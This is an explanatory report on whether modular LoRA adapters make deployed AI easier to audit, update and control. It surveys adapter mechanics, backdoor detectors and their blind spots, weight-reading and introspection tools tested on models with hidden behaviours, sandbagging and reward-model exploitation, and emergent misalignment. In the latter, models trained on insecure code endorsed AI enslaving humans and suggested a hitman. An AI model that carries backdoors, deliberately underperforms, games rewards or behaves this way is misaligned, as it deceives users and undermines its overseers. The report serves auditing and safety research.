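# Do modular adapters make deployed AI behavior easier to audit, update and control?

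## What an adapter is and what is claimed for it

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that engineers attach to a large AI model, called the base model, to change its behavior without changing its own weights. Companies use adapters to turn one general model into many specialized ones, such as a model for medical questions or one that follows a particular customer's rules about what to refuse. Because each behavior sits in its own file, vendors and some researchers argue that adapters also make deployed AI easier to govern. They say an operator can examine one file, withdraw a faulty one, and give each customer a different one. Critics answer that an attacker can also detach an adapter, and that changing one part of a neural network can affect other parts.

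A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them mostly by multiplying them by a series of large tables of numbers (matrices), and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The entries in those tables are the weights, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. According to John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), the leading models have more than a trillion weights, and their developers train them on tens of trillions of word fragments.

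Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of the desired behavior. It can start from very little data. For example, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each variant is a complete new copy of the model that someone has to store and run.

### Low-rank adaptation

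Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, dates from 2021 and is the commonest way to avoid those copies. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and uses in its place

W′ = W + γBA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is typically around 8 or 16. The constant γ scales the update. Training changes only A and B.

A layer in the base model takes a list of numbers x and computes Wx. The adapter uses A to reduce the same x to only r numbers, uses B to expand those to the length of the normal output, multiplies the result by γ and adds it to Wx. Setting γ to zero restores the base model exactly.

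Adapters save space because A and B are thin. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 16,000 in A and 16,000 in B. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, gives the totals for a whole model. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 1.7 billion weights. A rank-16 adapter on all of its attention and feed-forward matrices has 17.4 million, about one percent as many, and takes 35 MB at two bytes per weight.

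A small adapter file can make a large difference. The product BA has the same shape as W, so 32,000 stored numbers can shift all million entries of the matrix in the example above. The rank limits how varied the pattern of shifts can be, but not how large the shifts are. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) measured the overall size of the update in public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Four adapters that passed the paper's checks ranged from 1.07 to 16.62 on this measure, and another scored 0.02, which is effectively no change.

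Schulman's experiments, which compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, support the same conclusion. The two did equally well on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards good answers instead of supplying answers to imitate, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at small ranks. It fell behind when the training data held more information than the adapter could store. So an adapter's file size is a reasonable guide to how much new material it can hold, but a poor guide to how differently the model will behave.

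### Separate and merged adapters

Operators can deploy a trained adapter in two ways. They can keep A and B as separate files and compute the extra term on each request, or calculate W + γBA once and replace W with the result. Both methods give the same outputs apart from rounding. Engineers call the saved result a merged adapter, though the adapter is no longer a separate component. Thinking Machines Lab's *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* describes the result as an ordinary model that any compatible software can load, with no dependency on LoRA.

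NVIDIA describes the separate arrangement in its guide to NIM, its software for running models. Each adapter is stored under its own name, and a request includes the name of the adapter it needs. The server loads that adapter into memory and runs it with the shared base model, processing the request in the same batch as requests that use other adapters.

An adapter is modular in operation only if it is kept separate from the base model. The server can then answer one request with the adapter and the next without it, so a tester can compare the answers to the same question. If the adapter causes problems, the operator can detach it without interrupting service to other customers. Merging removes these options. If a weight is 3 in the base model and the adapter adds 2, the merged file stores 5, with no record of the two parts. An operator who kept the original base model can go back to it,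 but that means replacing the whole model, just as it would after full fine-tuning.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026), a survey of ways to modify trained models, makes the same distinction. It classes swappable LoRA adapters as modules that leave the base "unchanged and fully rollback-able". It concludes that when engineers make a model by combining the weights of several parents, nobody can attribute its behavior to any single parent. The result of a LoRA training run can be kept as a separate adapter or merged into a model's weights, so a customer or regulator who is told only that a product "uses LoRA" knows very little about whether the running system has a removable part.

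NVIDIA acknowledges that separate adapters respond more slowly and have lower throughput than a merged model. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for other firms, recommends merging to customers who serve a single trained model and want it to run as fast as the base. With many adapters, keeping them separate is more economical, because each purpose would otherwise need its own merged copy of the model. Fireworks AI offers up to 100 LoRA models on one shared base, according to *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?* A firm with one adapter therefore has the strongest reason to give up modularity, even though its system would be the simplest to audit.

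### Who holds the weights

Whether anyone can attach or detach an adapter also depends on who holds the base model, and three arrangements are common.

Sometimes a model's developer hosts it and never releases the weights. A Google Cloud customer who wants a tuned version of Gemini uploads examples, picks an "adapter size", and gets back a model name and an address to send requests to. Google handles everything else. The developer can also end the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company began closing its self-serve fine-tuning to customers in May 2026. From January 6, 2027, even active customers cannot start new training jobs, and their existing tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models.

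Apple shows that who controls the weights matters more than where they are. Its base model runs on customers' own phones and computers, but Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* requires developers to get special permission before shipping an adapter and to train a new one, about 160 MB in size, for each version of the base model. Apple later dropped support for adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*.

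In the second arrangement, a provider hosts a model, usually an open one, for many customers who bring their own adapters. Together AI's *Serve multiple LoRA adapters on one endpoint* describes how customers can attach, list and remove adapters while the service is running. AMD's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for its serving software, describes two modes the operator must choose between. Static mode fixes the list of adapters when the service starts, while dynamic mode allows changes at any time.

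Anyone can download and run an open-weight base model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*, a user can merge a downloaded adapter into a standalone model, serve it separately, or publish either version on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. No upstream developer can make users keep a particular adapter attached.

### The three claims and what each one needs

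*Building Production-Grade AI* (Ramachandra and Singh, 2026) makes all three governance claims. In it, two employees of the IT company Innova Solutions describe a product that puts LoRA adapters for medicine, mathematics, science, chemistry and physics on a base model with about 14 billion weights. They list "Isolated audits", "Domain-specific policies" and "Clear rollback paths" as governance abilities that single-piece models lack. They cite internal evaluations without giving figures, so the article shows what vendors promise but is weak evidence that the promises hold.

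An audit examines what a model or adapter does, to decide whether it is fit to deploy. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, uses the word more loosely. It promotes a setup in which every change to adapters and their configuration is "versioned, traceable, and auditable" because the settings are stored in a repository that logs each edit. The log records which adapter was live on a given day, but not how that adapter changed the model's answers.

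An audit of the adapter alone could settle that only if the adapter's effects were confined to its task. An auditor who tests a chemistry adapter only on chemistry will miss any change it makes to medical answers. Ramachandra and Singh write that adapters isolate domain behavior and avoid regressions across domains, but they also list "adapter interference" among the engineering problems they had to mitigate, and they continuously validate the system against general benchmarks. Red Hat warns that a poorly tuned adapter can make the model lose knowledge from its original training. These remarks are not measurements, but they come from companies with something to sell, and they suggest that the people who build these systems do not rely on an adapter's effects staying within its task.

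The auditor also needs the right base model, because an adapter is worth auditing only together with the exact base it is used with. *Audit Before You Merge* compared the base version that each public adapter declared with the version under test. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, and two of a set of four for a Mistral model declared an older version. Those two Mistral adapters had updates of normal size, so a check of size alone would have missed the mismatch.

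A rollback returns a deployed system to an earlier version after someone finds a fault. Afdideh and colleagues argue that adapters suit rollbacks because swapping or removing a module leaves the base model unchanged. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) similarly argue, in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, that a developer can update safety behavior held in an adapter without retraining the base.

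A rollback restores the old behavior only if the operator still has the earlier adapter as an adapter revision, a saved version that has its own identifier and that nobody can alter. The rest of the system must also match what it was when that revision worked, including the base model, any other adapters, the system prompt, and the router, the software that decides which adapter serves a request. Chen and colleagues changed only the base model, moving personal movie-tagging adapters for 19 users onto a refreshed version of it. The adapters loaded without trouble, but the new combination got wrong 23% of the answers that the old one had got right.

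The third claim is that each customer can have its own policy. NVIDIA suggests separate adapters for companies that serve personalized models to their customers, and Apple's training guide listed following a specific policy as one reason to train an adapter. Ramachandra and Singh currently offer policies by domain and plan to add customer-specific adapters.

Controlling behavior through adapters requires someone who decides which adapter is attached and can enforce that decision. In NVIDIA's design, the request names the adapter, so an operator who wants to hold one customer to a strict policy must also stop that customer from naming a looser adapter or none. That requires access control, which the adapter doesn't provide. A hosting company can enforce such a rule, but a developer that publishes its weights can't, because whoever runs the model chooses what to load.

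### What adapters compete with

Vendors tend to compare adapters with retraining the whole model, the comparison that most favors adapters. Krishna and colleagues describe the drawbacks of full retraining. Training safety into all the weights adds no overhead when the model runs, but it mixes safety with everything else the model does. Responding to a newly discovered threat then requires retraining and redeploying the full model, and the training often worsens performance on unrelated tasks.

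A separate filter model avoids that problem without any adapter. It checks the main model's inputs, outputs, or both, and blocks whatever violates a policy. Krishna and colleagues grant that operators can update a filter quickly and write a different policy for each application. They object that a second model takes time and computing power, which often pushes operators toward smaller and weaker filters. Afdideh and colleagues leave filters out of their classification because filters do not modify the model, but they note that regulators may still care about filters.

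A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation, takes even less work to change than an adapter because editing it requires no training. Apple told developers to get as much as they could from prompts, and from letting the model call outside tools, before they considered an adapter, because adapters need training data and have to be retrained after operating-system updates. It recommended adapters where prompting had failed to reach the required accuracy or consistency, or where long prompts slowed every call.

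Prompts and filters can already be separate, replaceable and different for each customer, so an adapter is worth using only if it changes behavior more reliably than a prompt or more cheaply than a filter. It is also harder to audit than a system prompt, which anyone can read, because an auditor can't tell what an adapter does by reading 17 million weights and has to use other methods.

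## Finding out what an adapter has changed

An adapter's file holds every change that training made to the base model's weights. That helps an auditor only if a tool can turn those numbers into a finding, such as "this adapter makes the model flatter its users". The simplest tools compute a few statistics from the weights and flag adapters that look unusual. More ambitious ones train a language model to take the weights as input and answer questions about them, or attach a second adapter that gets the modified model to describe its own behavior. The tools that can reveal the most also require running the base model.

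### Statistics computed from the weights

Most research on weight statistics aims to detect backdoors. A backdoored adapter behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of letters, and then produces whatever its author chose. Ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Checking the weights requires neither knowing the trigger nor running the model, so a site like Hugging Face could in principle check every upload.

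Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector of this kind. It relies on the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces. An update ΔW = γBA of rank r splits into r of them:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output. The number σ, the singular value, gives the strength of the piece, and the pieces run from strongest to weakest. The detector computes five measures from each update:

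- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of ΔW
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is the strongest piece's share of the total strength
- the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is piece k's share of the total strength; it is low when a few pieces dominate
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest

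For example, four pieces of strength 1 have a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. Strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.7 and an entropy of 0.94. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to be lopsided like the second example, because a backdoor mostly connects one trigger to one response, and a few strong pieces can do that.

The detector calculates the five measures for the query, key, value and output projections, four matrices in the attention mechanism, which is the part of a layer that draws in information from earlier words. A logistic regression then multiplies each of the 20 numbers by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. For each model family, the researchers fitted the regression and its threshold on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each type. The detector labeled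 every test adapter correctly for all three families (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B).

That perfect score covers a narrow set of cases. The backdoored adapters had one of two triggers, the letters "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and both triggers appeared in calibration as well as testing. The clean test adapters came from four datasets of instructions, math problems and reading questions, all of which were also used in calibration. The main experiment used rank-16 updates to the attention matrices of a single layer, whereas the phone adapters that Chen and colleagues studied changed every attention and feed-forward matrix. The sample is also small, since zero false alarms among fifty clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

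The larger limitation is that the detector looks only for backdoors that respond to a trigger. An adapter that gives bad medical advice to everyone has no trigger, and neither does one that makes the model less willing to refuse. The classifier wasn't calibrated to flag either, so "clean" means only "without one of these backdoors". The researchers also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector, and they leave detecting adapters from attackers who are as an open problem.

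Even for backdoors, a statistic that works on one base model may fail on another. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to detect prompts that try to hijack a model, and backdoored some of them to accept any prompt that began with a certain phrase. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the variation in update size from one matrix to another separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, was 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. On the 7B version of the same model, the AUC fell to 0.65 because the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. On Llama 3.2 1B it was 0.56, although a different statistic, the average size of the updates, separated the two groups perfectly.

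The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is fairly easy to fix, since an adapter's configuration file includes its rank. The dependence on the base model is harder to deal with, because someone has to train a new set of clean and backdoored adapters for each base model before the statistic is useful.

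Lelle also tested the adapters by running them with a varied set of phrases in front of ordinary prompts and looking for phrases that changed the answers. The test's thresholds worked on both other base models without adjustment. When the set included phrases similar to the trigger, the AUC was 1.0. Without such phrases, the AUC was about 0.92, and the test caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. It did worse on a trigger made of common English words, where one of its two measures failed completely.

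Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, found a similar weakness in statistics when they tested them on tiny networks of about 2,000 weights. A measure aimed at one type of backdoor had an AUC of 0.93 on that type, but only 0.52 on a backdoor that took a different route through the network and 0.45 on a much fainter version of the original. They then trained a small language model to read the weights, using only harmless abnormalities as examples. Its AUC was between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four types of backdoor they tried. But at the setting where it caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it wrongly flagged 20% of the clean networks.

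### Models trained to read the weights

An auditor can use a score to flag an adapter that looks suspicious, but the score doesn't show what the adapter does. The weights hold some of that information. In *W2T* (2026), simple classifiers could use an adapter's weights to predict attributes of its training data, such as which facial features or emotions the data covered, and a regression could predict the adapter's accuracy on a test.

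Getting a full description out of an adapter is much harder, as Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) showed in *From LoRA to Language* with "skills", documents that tell a model how to handle a class of tasks. They turned each document into an adapter for Qwen3-8B and tried to recover the document from the adapter. Updates for different skills were mostly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction. Only 11.6% of an update's energy (its squared size) was specific to the skill, but that was enough for a trained encoder to pick the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters.

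But the models used to write the documents from the weights recovered at most 23% of the key instructions, while returning the training document closest to the adapter recovered 27%. Giving one of these models the wrong adapter lowered its score only from 22.7% to 22.5%. The model had learned what skill documents tend to contain and was using almost no information from the adapter. An auditor couldn't detect this from its fluent reports alone, so any tool that reads weights needs this wrong-adapter check before its reports count as evidence.

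*LoRAcles* (2026) gets further, using far more training data and a copy of the base model to read the weights. A LoRAcle is a language model fine-tuned to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. The *LoRAcle* model card describes the procedure for a version built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model from Alibaba. In each of the model's 48 layers, software applies an SVD to each of seven matrix groups' updates and keeps the 16 strongest pieces from each group. For each piece it saves one pattern of 2,048 numbers, either the one the piece responds to or the one it adds, which gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 patterns. The software adds these to the base model's internal state near the first layers, at placeholder positions in the prompt, so that the model processes them much as it would words. The user's question follows, and the model writes an answer.

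Training the LoRAcle needs no hand-written labels. The developers train many small adapters, each on a few documents of ordinary pre-training text, and then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents given only the adapter. One example in the published *LoRAcles* training data concerns an adapter trained on advice for managing asthma. The question is "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?", and the target answer covers triggers, prevention and daily coping techniques. For Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, the developers used up to 100,000 adapters. Performance rose smoothly with the number of adapters, although they expect the method may need changes to scale further.

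LoRAcles pass the wrong-adapter check. On 181 adapters absent from its training data, the Qwen3-Coder version had an average loss on the correct answer of 1.80 with the right weights, 2.49 with random numbers and 2.68 with another adapter's weights. A lower loss means the model gave the correct answer a higher probability. The wrong weights were worse than random numbers because the model relied on what they encoded.

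The standard test for tools like this is AuditBench, a set of 56 fine-tuned models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a hidden loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviors when asked. *LoRAcles* reports the best results on AuditBench at the time of its release. The paper also describes LoRAcles as the first tool with any real success at stating a backdoor's trigger when the trigger is a topic or meaning rather than a fixed string.

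Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the grading. The card for one Qwen3-14B version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, reports a peak score of 48.2%, counting a model as solved if any of six generated descriptions matches a fixed reference. According to the card, grading against looser wordings inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, which is larger than most differences between competing tools.

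*LoRAcles* warns that its models are prone to hallucination and currently report only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. The Qwen3-Coder card adds that its version recovers topics reliably but can attach the wrong name to the right event. Missed changes are the more serious problem for an auditor, because a tester can check an invented finding by running the adapter on a few prompts but has nothing to check when a finding is missing. For example, if a company trains an adapter on thousands of customer-service conversations, a small share of which teach it to mislead people about refunds, the models might report the customer-service style and miss the deception.

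### Models trained to describe themselves

Swadha and colleagues got better results by running the adapter. They attached it to its base model and trained a small second adapter on top, so that the combined model wrote the document. This recovered 39–44% of the key instructions, compared with about 1.5% when another skill's adapter was attached. Their explanation is that an update affects a model's output only through what the network computes with it. A tool that reads the raw numbers has to learn to imitate that computation, which running the adapter performs directly.

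However, about 39% of what the combined model wrote had no support in the original document, and the good results came from adapters whose training had stored the document's text. When the researchers trained adapters only on answers shaped by the document, which they say is the common case in practice, recovery fell to 1–2%. For those adapters, they had an AI agent run the base model with and without the adapter and write up the differences. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the write-up restored 58–71% of the performance the adapter had added. But where the behavior was easy to guess, an agent that had no adapter and learned from its scores did as well, so the write-up wasn't evidence of what the adapter contained.

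Other researchers train a model to answer questions about itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, introduced one such method, called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known change, and trained a single adapter that could be added to any of them to make it describe its own fine-tuning. This worked well for hidden topics like those it was trained on, but according to Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, it did not generalize to other kinds of behavior.

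Shenoy and colleagues scaled the method up. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B into 682 variants across eight categories. Some variants brought up tidal pools in any context, some played a harmful role such as downplaying fire risks, and some had a quirk that appeared only in a small share of their answers. Each variant came with a first-person description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The researchers then trained one introspection adapter A across many of these variants, minimizing

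L(A) = −E[log p(y | x)], with p computed by the model M + Δᵢ + A

Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the frozen change that gave variant i its behavior, x is a question such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?", and y is the correct description. The loss is low when the combined model assigns high probability to the correct description. Since the same A has to work on every variant, it can't just store one answer, and the information about each variant has to come from Δᵢ. A further round of training used pairs of the model's own reports and rewarded the more accurate one, to reduce reports of behaviors the variant doesn't have.

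On AuditBench, the researchers gave the introspection adapter to an AI agent that could also chat with the model it was investigating. The agent submitted ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool, which needed no access to the weights, and 44% with the best existing tool that used the model's internals. Using the weights therefore raised the best success rate by six percentage points.

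Without the agent, the introspection adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. A single correct report was enough for a model to count, even if many others were wrong. On Qwen3-14B, a smaller base model, roughly 15% of a standard introspection adapter's individual answers named the right behavior, based on figures in *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026). At that rate, an investigator who didn't already know the answer would have to pick out the true reports from several times as many false ones.

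The tool also had limited success with a model that had many behaviors at once. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Across 100 questions, the introspection adapter brought out 16 of the model's 52 behaviors, compared with 2 without it. But the model's answers never included the goal that tied these behaviors together, which was to score well with the reward model. The tool was also tested on two models that deliberately underperform, which ten other detection methods had failed to catch reliably. Some kind of deliberate underperformance was described in 33% of the reports on these models, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behavior. That difference would be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it wouldn't support a conclusion about any one of them.

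Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives. On a model with no implanted behavior, the introspection adapter tends to report behaviors from its own training set, and this is worst on the untouched base model. So an auditor can't treat a worrying report as a finding until ordinary testing has confirmed it. The adapter's accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of training examples. Adding harmless role-play models to the training set cut the rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because so many benign examples made the adapter less likely to report harm.

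Boëlle and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that introspection adapters generalize poorly partly because they memorize the models in their training set. With 520 training models, the loss was close to zero after 300 steps, by which point the adapter had seen each model about 18 times, and further training made it slightly worse on AuditBench. The researchers then averaged the weights of two training models and had the adapter describe the mixture, which creates new training cases without any new fine-tuning. This raised the share of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. In the hardest of AuditBench's four groups of models, the gain was under half a point, and the original method had barely improved on using no introspection adapter. The researchers suspect that those models are too unlike anything in the training set.

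### Changes nobody implanted

All the AuditBench models had behaviors that someone had deliberately trained in. Real adapters more often go wrong by accident. For example, a company may train on ordinary support conversations and make the model less willing to refuse harmful requests, or narrow training may make a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

Deliberately modified models may also be unusually easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An introspection adapter could learn to rely on such traces and then fail on a model without them. Shenoy and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting training answers that revealed the behavior and mixing ordinary chat data into several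 categories, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that hosted the research.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested accidental changes directly. They downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face, whose training tasks were not necessarily related to safety. They ran each on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and used a language model to score how far each adapted model complied. The difference from the base model's score showed whether the adapter had made the model safer, riskier or neither in each category. They trained introspection adapters to report this change, holding out some adapters and categories for testing.

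The table gives the percentage of correct answers on adapters that the tools had not seen in training. The possible answers were "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier". "Difference-aware" refers to the researchers' own version, which processes the base model's output and the adapter's contribution separately. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
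|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest training answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Difference-aware introspection adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The standard introspection adapter beat the constant answer in only one of the four columns. The difference-aware version beat it in all four, but by less than one point in the last.

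Accuracy alone is a little unfair to these tools, because a constant answer never detects a change. On macro-F1, which weights the three answers equally, the constant answer scored 26 for Qwen on familiar categories and the standard introspection adapter scored 61, so the tools do detect something. But the probe also scored 61, and Yoshida and colleagues concede that these results don't show a clear practical advantage for introspection. The test set had only about 20 adapters across the two base models, so gaps of a few points may not mean much.

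Unlike the probe, the introspection adapters can produce a written description. Their longer reports were far better than the unaided fine-tuned model's in every setting, though their quality fell for categories left out of training.

An operator with one adapter may not need any of this. The researchers got their correct answers by running 1,523 prompts through the model, and an operator can do the same. The researchers present introspection as a first check that takes little compute, to be run before a full benchmark, which makes sense for someone who has hundreds of adapters to screen.

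### What the separate file adds

These checks depend less on the adapter being a separate file than vendors suggest. An auditor who has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one can subtract the first from the second to get the change. For a merged LoRA adapter, the result is γBA apart from rounding, so an SVD returns the same singular values, and all five of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' measures would come out the same. The separate file saves some computation, because their method gets the singular values from a 16-by-16 matrix instead of the full-size one.

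The same subtraction works for full fine-tuning, but the difference between two matrices with 2,048 rows and columns can have 2,048 pieces, far more than a LoRAcle takes as input. The method on the Qwen3-Coder card keeps the 16 strongest and drops the rest. This truncated SVD is the rank-16 matrix numerically closest to the full change, but a weak piece can still matter for behavior, especially if it affects only rare inputs. A rank-16 adapter loses nothing at this step. *LoRAcles* reports that its readers could describe some learned behaviors from a full fine-tune, so a low-rank adapter isn't strictly necessary. It is hard to tell from AuditBench how much worse the readers do on full fine-tunes because, according to a LessWrong post, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, all 56 of its models were trained with LoRA.

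Introspection adapters depend even less on having the change in a separate file. During training, Shenoy and colleagues merged each variant's change into the base model before attaching the introspection adapter. The method can even find behaviors that were in the base model from the start, though less often. For two AuditBench behaviors, 22% and 26% of answers were correct when the behavior was added after the introspection adapter's training, compared with 8% and 10% when it was in the base model from the start.

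The clearest benefit of separation shows up in Yoshida and colleagues' difference-aware version. On Qwen, with new adapters and new categories, it scored 32.5 on the five-label version of the task when given the base model's output and the adapter's contribution separately, and 17.5 when given only their sum. An auditor with a merged model could rebuild the two parts by subtraction, but only with the exact base model.

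A separate adapter file therefore mainly helps when the auditor doesn't have the base model or isn't sure which one was used. If a company attaches the adapter to its own verified copy of the base model, it knows that the file contains the whole change. With a merged model, the company has to trust the vendor about which base it came from, and if the vendor is wrong, subtracting that base's weights mixes the adapter's effect with unrelated differences. An auditor with no base to compare against has to rely on tools like Kabra and colleagues' reader, which has worked only on networks of about 2,000 weights.

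When a provider hosts a model without releasing it, outsiders have neither the adapter nor the base model, so auditing falls to the provider. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested what a provider could do without examining weights. Their AI agent could read a customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety benchmarks on it. The agent audited eight harmful fine-tuning jobs from the research literature and five benign ones, 20 times each.

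With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%. There were only 100 benign audits, so that result depends on allowing a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the same setup caught only 6.2%, while a setup with fewer tools caught 45.3%. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and a current one would probably do better. Reading the training data was the most useful individual tool. At the 1% false-positive rate, it caught 23.1% of harmful jobs, while questioning the models caught 1.4%. A downloaded adapter usually comes without its training data, so an auditor with only the weights may know less about it than a provider with good records. The agent also had trouble with benign jobs that had accidentally weakened the model's safety.

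Lelle's test, which runs the adapters, also worked on other base models, but the tools that read weights and the introspection adapters each have to be set up for a specific one. Weight statistics need recalibrating for each base model, the patterns that a LoRAcle reads are meaningless in any other model, and an introspection adapter works only with the exact version it was trained on. Boëlle and colleagues think this suits the industry, because a company can train one auditing tool and use it on every adapter that anyone makes for that base. Training the tool takes a lot of upfront work, since someone has to produce hundreds or thousands of example models with known changes, and the company has to repeat that work whenever it moves to a new base model.

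## How far an adapter's effects spread beyond its task

An auditor has to run prompts to confirm what weight-reading tools and introspection adapters report. Running only prompts from the adapter's own task would take the least work, but that is enough only if the adapter's training leaves the model's other answers unchanged. Training often changes those answers too, though how much depends on the training data, the base model and, to an uncomfortable degree, how the tester measures it.

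### Why an update reaches unrelated requests

The server adds the adapter's term, γBAx, for every word of every request that it runs with the adapter. The subject of the request does not appear in the formula. When an SVD splits the update into pieces, each piece adds

σₖ(vₖ · x)uₖ

to the layer's output, where vₖ · x measures how strongly the input x matches the pattern that the piece responds to. The term is zero only if the input doesn't match the pattern at all. Suppose a typical chemistry question has a match of 5 and a tax question has a match of 1. The tax question then gets a push in the same direction at a fifth of the strength.

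That push may change nothing, or it may change an answer when the model was already close to giving a different one, and later layers can shrink or amplify it. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent unwanted changes on other tasks, because the loss counts only the training examples. If an adapter is trained only on chemistry questions, its loss is the same whether or not it makes tax answers worse.

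### Misbehavior from a narrow task

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example also misbehaves on subjects the training never covered. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

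The researchers measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each and had another model score them for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three control models did not misbehave in this way. One was trained on secure code. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for the security holes, for instance to teach a class. The third was trained to comply with harmful requests and did so, but it didn't give malicious answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. An auditor who tested only refusals would therefore have missed their malicious answers to ordinary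 questions, such as recommending murder to an unhappy spouse.

### Very small adapters

Even a small update can produce this effect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that later researchers produced it with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3%, and adapters trained on secure code stayed near zero.

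Their explanation is that a small adapter is too small to learn a dedicated way of writing insecure code. The base model already has an internal direction associated with malicious characters, and strengthening it is an easy way to make insecure code more likely. Consistent with this, the weight changes in the insecure-code adapters were concentrated along that direction at 3.7 times the rate expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code.

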